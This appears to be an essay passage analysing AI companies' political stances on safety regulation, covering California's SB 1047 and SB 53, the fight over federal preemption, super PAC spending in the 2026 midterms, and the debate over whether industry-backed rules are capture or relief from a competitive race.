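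California's SB 1047 was an early test of what companies would accept. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. But the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company couldn't have avoided it by moving its engineers elsewhere. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading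 AI companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic brought in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. Lost profit can't explain much of the resistance to laws like SB 53, unless companies fear that such laws will lead to stricter ones. SB 1047 probably worried companies much more because it threatened them with lawsuits over a catastrophe.

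New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. By then much of the industry was asking Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Abiri quotes what companies told the White House that March. Google called for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine America's lead, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government.

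In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that the industry's main demand was still one national framework. The industry argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. A company worried only about conflicting rules should be satisfied with a strict national law. It should also oppose banning state laws without replacing them, because that would leave its rivals free to cut corners. Anthropic takes roughly this position. When it announced a political donation in February 2026, it said it opposes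 preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Election spending in 2026

The fight over state laws spread to congressional elections. Both sides used super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national framework. Fortune (2025) reported that it would back friendly candidates in both parties and take the same approach as David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time. Its donors say they want to keep the United States from losing to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

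The network says it has raised much more than its filings show. It claimed that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news site NOTUS, but its election filings for that year show about $50 million. By April 2026, the claimed total was more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The claimed totals include money for affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't check the totals.

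Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online database built on campaign filings, lists $80.8 million in donations to the network's super PACs. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. These four people gave about 93 percent of the total.

Public First, the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic says the group can't use either gift to influence any candidate's election.

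That restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other money on elections. The sources of that other money are mostly secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* complained that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly disclosed donor, so at least $5.5 million of what it had raised came from unnamed donors. According to filings through the end of September, the nonprofit supplied about four-fifths of the money that the network's three super PACs raised.

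| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named individual donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Dario Amodei, $1 million; other Anthropic employees, about $2.4 million together |
| Spending on elections | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

The figures for Public First combine the *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* pages of Transformer's campaign finance tracker.

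### The Bores race and the November results

Alex Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Nearly all the money Leading the Future spent attacking candidates was spent against him.

The campaign probably had a purpose beyond one seat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how crypto and AI groups have built up large funds to punish politicians who oppose them and reward their allies. If the attack on Bores persuaded ten other legislators to drop their bills, it would have cost less than $1 million per legislator.

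Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. The result may have frightened some legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it doesn't show that voters wanted weaker rules.

The AI groups were more cautious after that. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and most of the money had gone to the primaries. Leading the Future, the larger network, spent modestly on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Such spending can't do much to change who sits in Congress, but it may make the winners grateful.

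*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress in November and that the groups favouring faster AI development had few victories to show for their money. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

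White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and that most of the money they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

The results are better evidence of voters' views on data centres than of their views on frontier safety. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. This also limits Stigler's argument. A large public can organise when the harm is close to home and easy to see, as it is with a data centre but not with the risk of a catastrophe.

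### Developers, investors and chip makers

A rule that slowed AI development would affect parts of the industry differently. In the example with three developers, each saves $12 billion a year by no longer having to keep up with the others. Much of that money would otherwise have gone to chip makers and data centre owners. A chip maker could therefore have good reason to oppose such a rule even if every developer wanted it.

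Investors' interests differ. A fund with a large stake in a leading developer might gain from a rule that protected that developer's lead, whereas Andreessen Horowitz has backed many smaller companies that might want to overtake today's leaders.

The developers disagree too. Google wanted state laws overridden. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections and had spent $1.9 million through them by late June 2026, according to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

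OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful pair to compare because they are so alike. They sell similar products to similar customers, depend on the same kinds of chips, and were both preparing to go public in 2026. Yet OpenAI's president helped fund one network and Anthropic helped fund the opposing one, which suggests that profit and rivalry alone don't decide a company's politics.

Anthropic probably supports regulation partly because of its founders' beliefs, since they left OpenAI over safety. There are also commercial reasons, since a rule costs a company less if it already does what the rule requires, and supporting regulation may help Anthropic win cautious customers.

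The companies are also divided internally. Brockman's donations were personal, and a company's president doesn't speak for all its staff. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 to Public First's main super PAC, an OpenAI employee gave $5,000, and a Meta researcher gave $100,000 to the PAC's two sister committees. These sums are small next to $25 million. A company's apparent political position may therefore depend largely on which of its people are rich and willing to give.

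### Asking for more evidence

Opponents of AI rules often say that governments should wait for better evidence of harm. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

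Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence before acting could delay governments for a very long time if companies don't have to produce any. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Lawyers also advise them not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

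Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same tactic. Casper and colleagues present a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking, a 1990 paper on climate change and a 2024 letter against SB 1047, black out the subjects, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also criticise a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy, because it didn't disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors.

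The resemblance shows that people can misuse a call for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is stalling. Casper and colleagues quote some independent academics, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the risk from AGI. Amodei used to favour waiting for clearer evidence but later supported stronger rules.

Casper and colleagues suggest a better way to judge the argument, which is to separate rules about what developers may build from rules about the procedures they must follow, such as registering large models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess the risks. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a poor reason to postpone a reporting duty, since the reports would reduce the uncertainty. They list 15 procedural measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the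 United States one.

A company that sincerely wanted more evidence would therefore oppose a ban but support compulsory reporting, much as Anthropic did with SB 53. Its request for evidence would be much harder to believe if it also fought the rules that would produce it. The company could still object that the reports might reveal trade secrets or lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues accept that reporting can lead to stricter laws, but answer that a democracy shouldn't avoid learning about what it is using.

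### The argument from national rivalry

According to another common argument, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, because the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs the added danger.

Abiri thinks the argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that a country can keep its lead, but the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and he cites research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. The third is that speed makes a country safer, but unregulated AI could escape its makers' control or help terrorists make biological weapons.

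Abiri's figure for the shrinking gap can support either side. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little lasting advantage by dropping its rules. But a short delay could also erase such a small lead. The evidence from environmental law may not apply well to AI, because an emissions rule changes how a factory runs, while a rule that slows AI is meant to delay the product.

Companies can use the fear of China to oppose almost any unwelcome rule, including rules unrelated to AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate appearance included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. But a company can believe in the rivalry and still support regulation, as Anthropic does. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries, and in 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it supported the effort to strengthen "America's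 dominance" in AI.

Chinese officials may be reasoning similarly. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance, though it kept strict controls on their content. If each government weakens its rules because it expects the other to, both take on more risk without gaining an advantage.

### Agreement on outside testing

In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to examine powerful models before release, and that all three wanted the United States to set the terms instead of leaving them to individual states. They disagreed about who should have the last word:

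- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the start, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.
- Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and might become compulsory.
- Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries.

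The heads of three rival companies were asking for rules that would cover them all, which seems to fit the competition explanation. But their support for outside testing is weaker evidence than their reaction to a limit on speed would be, because testing doesn't necessarily slow anyone down. Large developers already test their models and have the staff to deal with inspectors, so a testing rule would mean little extra work for them.

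The timing suggests another motive. The US government had already restricted or delayed access to new models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Once officials had begun to intervene without settled rules, a predictable system would have looked more attractive, even to a company that would have preferred no regulation.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge are suspicious of this kind of agreement. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), they argue that companies can use safety techniques, including model evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This criticism applies least to Amodei's plan and most to Hassabis's, because the industry would fund the body Hassabis proposes and could at first decline its reviews. The same evaluation could replace regulation under Hassabis's plan and be the basis for it under Amodei's, depending on who can act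 on the result.

### Self-serving rules or relief from the race

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when he said the company was using fear to get the rules it wanted. He made the same charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan for pacing AI development, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks fears that strict rules would crush start-ups and leave a few large companies in control.

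Dave Karpf and Sacks come to similar conclusions about Anthropic, although Sacks wants less regulation and Karpf wants the government to regulate without taking the industry's advice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers Amodei sincere but argues that he supports regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage". The company was ahead in the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he wasn't worried enough to postpone selling its shares.

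Karpf's best argument is that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company may not be independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for $80,000 will probably apply for one of those jobs, and may hesitate to offend the company she hopes to join. If she earns as much as Anthropic's own staff, somebody with an interest in the company may be paying her. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they watch, but they have legal authority. Karpf compares Amodei's evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

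In his November essay, Amodei addresses some of this by calling for compulsory assessments and a government power to block dangerous training, but his proposals don't solve the problem of pay. A public agency funded by a levy on all developers could offer high salaries without depending on any one of them, though its staff might still hope to move to a company later.

Both critics rely on the fact that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it proposes. But if developers are trapped in a race, any rule that frees them from it will benefit them. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar case in 1973. Ice hockey players went without helmets because wearing one put a player at a slight disadvantage, yet many would have voted for a rule that made everyone wear one. Such a rule would not be regulatory capture, because it would protect the players without harming anyone else.

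The two differ in how the rule treats people outside the agreement. The limits Anthropic wants would leave most start-ups alone, but they would still affect any that tried to reach the frontier, where the leaders have most to gain from keeping others out. Customers might also pay more for older models. The public would have to gain enough safety to make up for this, and whether it would doesn't depend on the company's motives.

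On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because their customers then get less for their money. The plaintiffs would have to show that the leaders had reached an agreement, since each company may slow down on its own.

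Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. That November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought regulators should explain what the law allows.

The risk of antitrust lawsuits gives developers a practical reason to ask for legislation. American courts have long protected companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition, but they don't protect private agreements that would have the same effect. A developer that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would therefore have to lobby for a rule, as would one that wanted to shut out its competitors.
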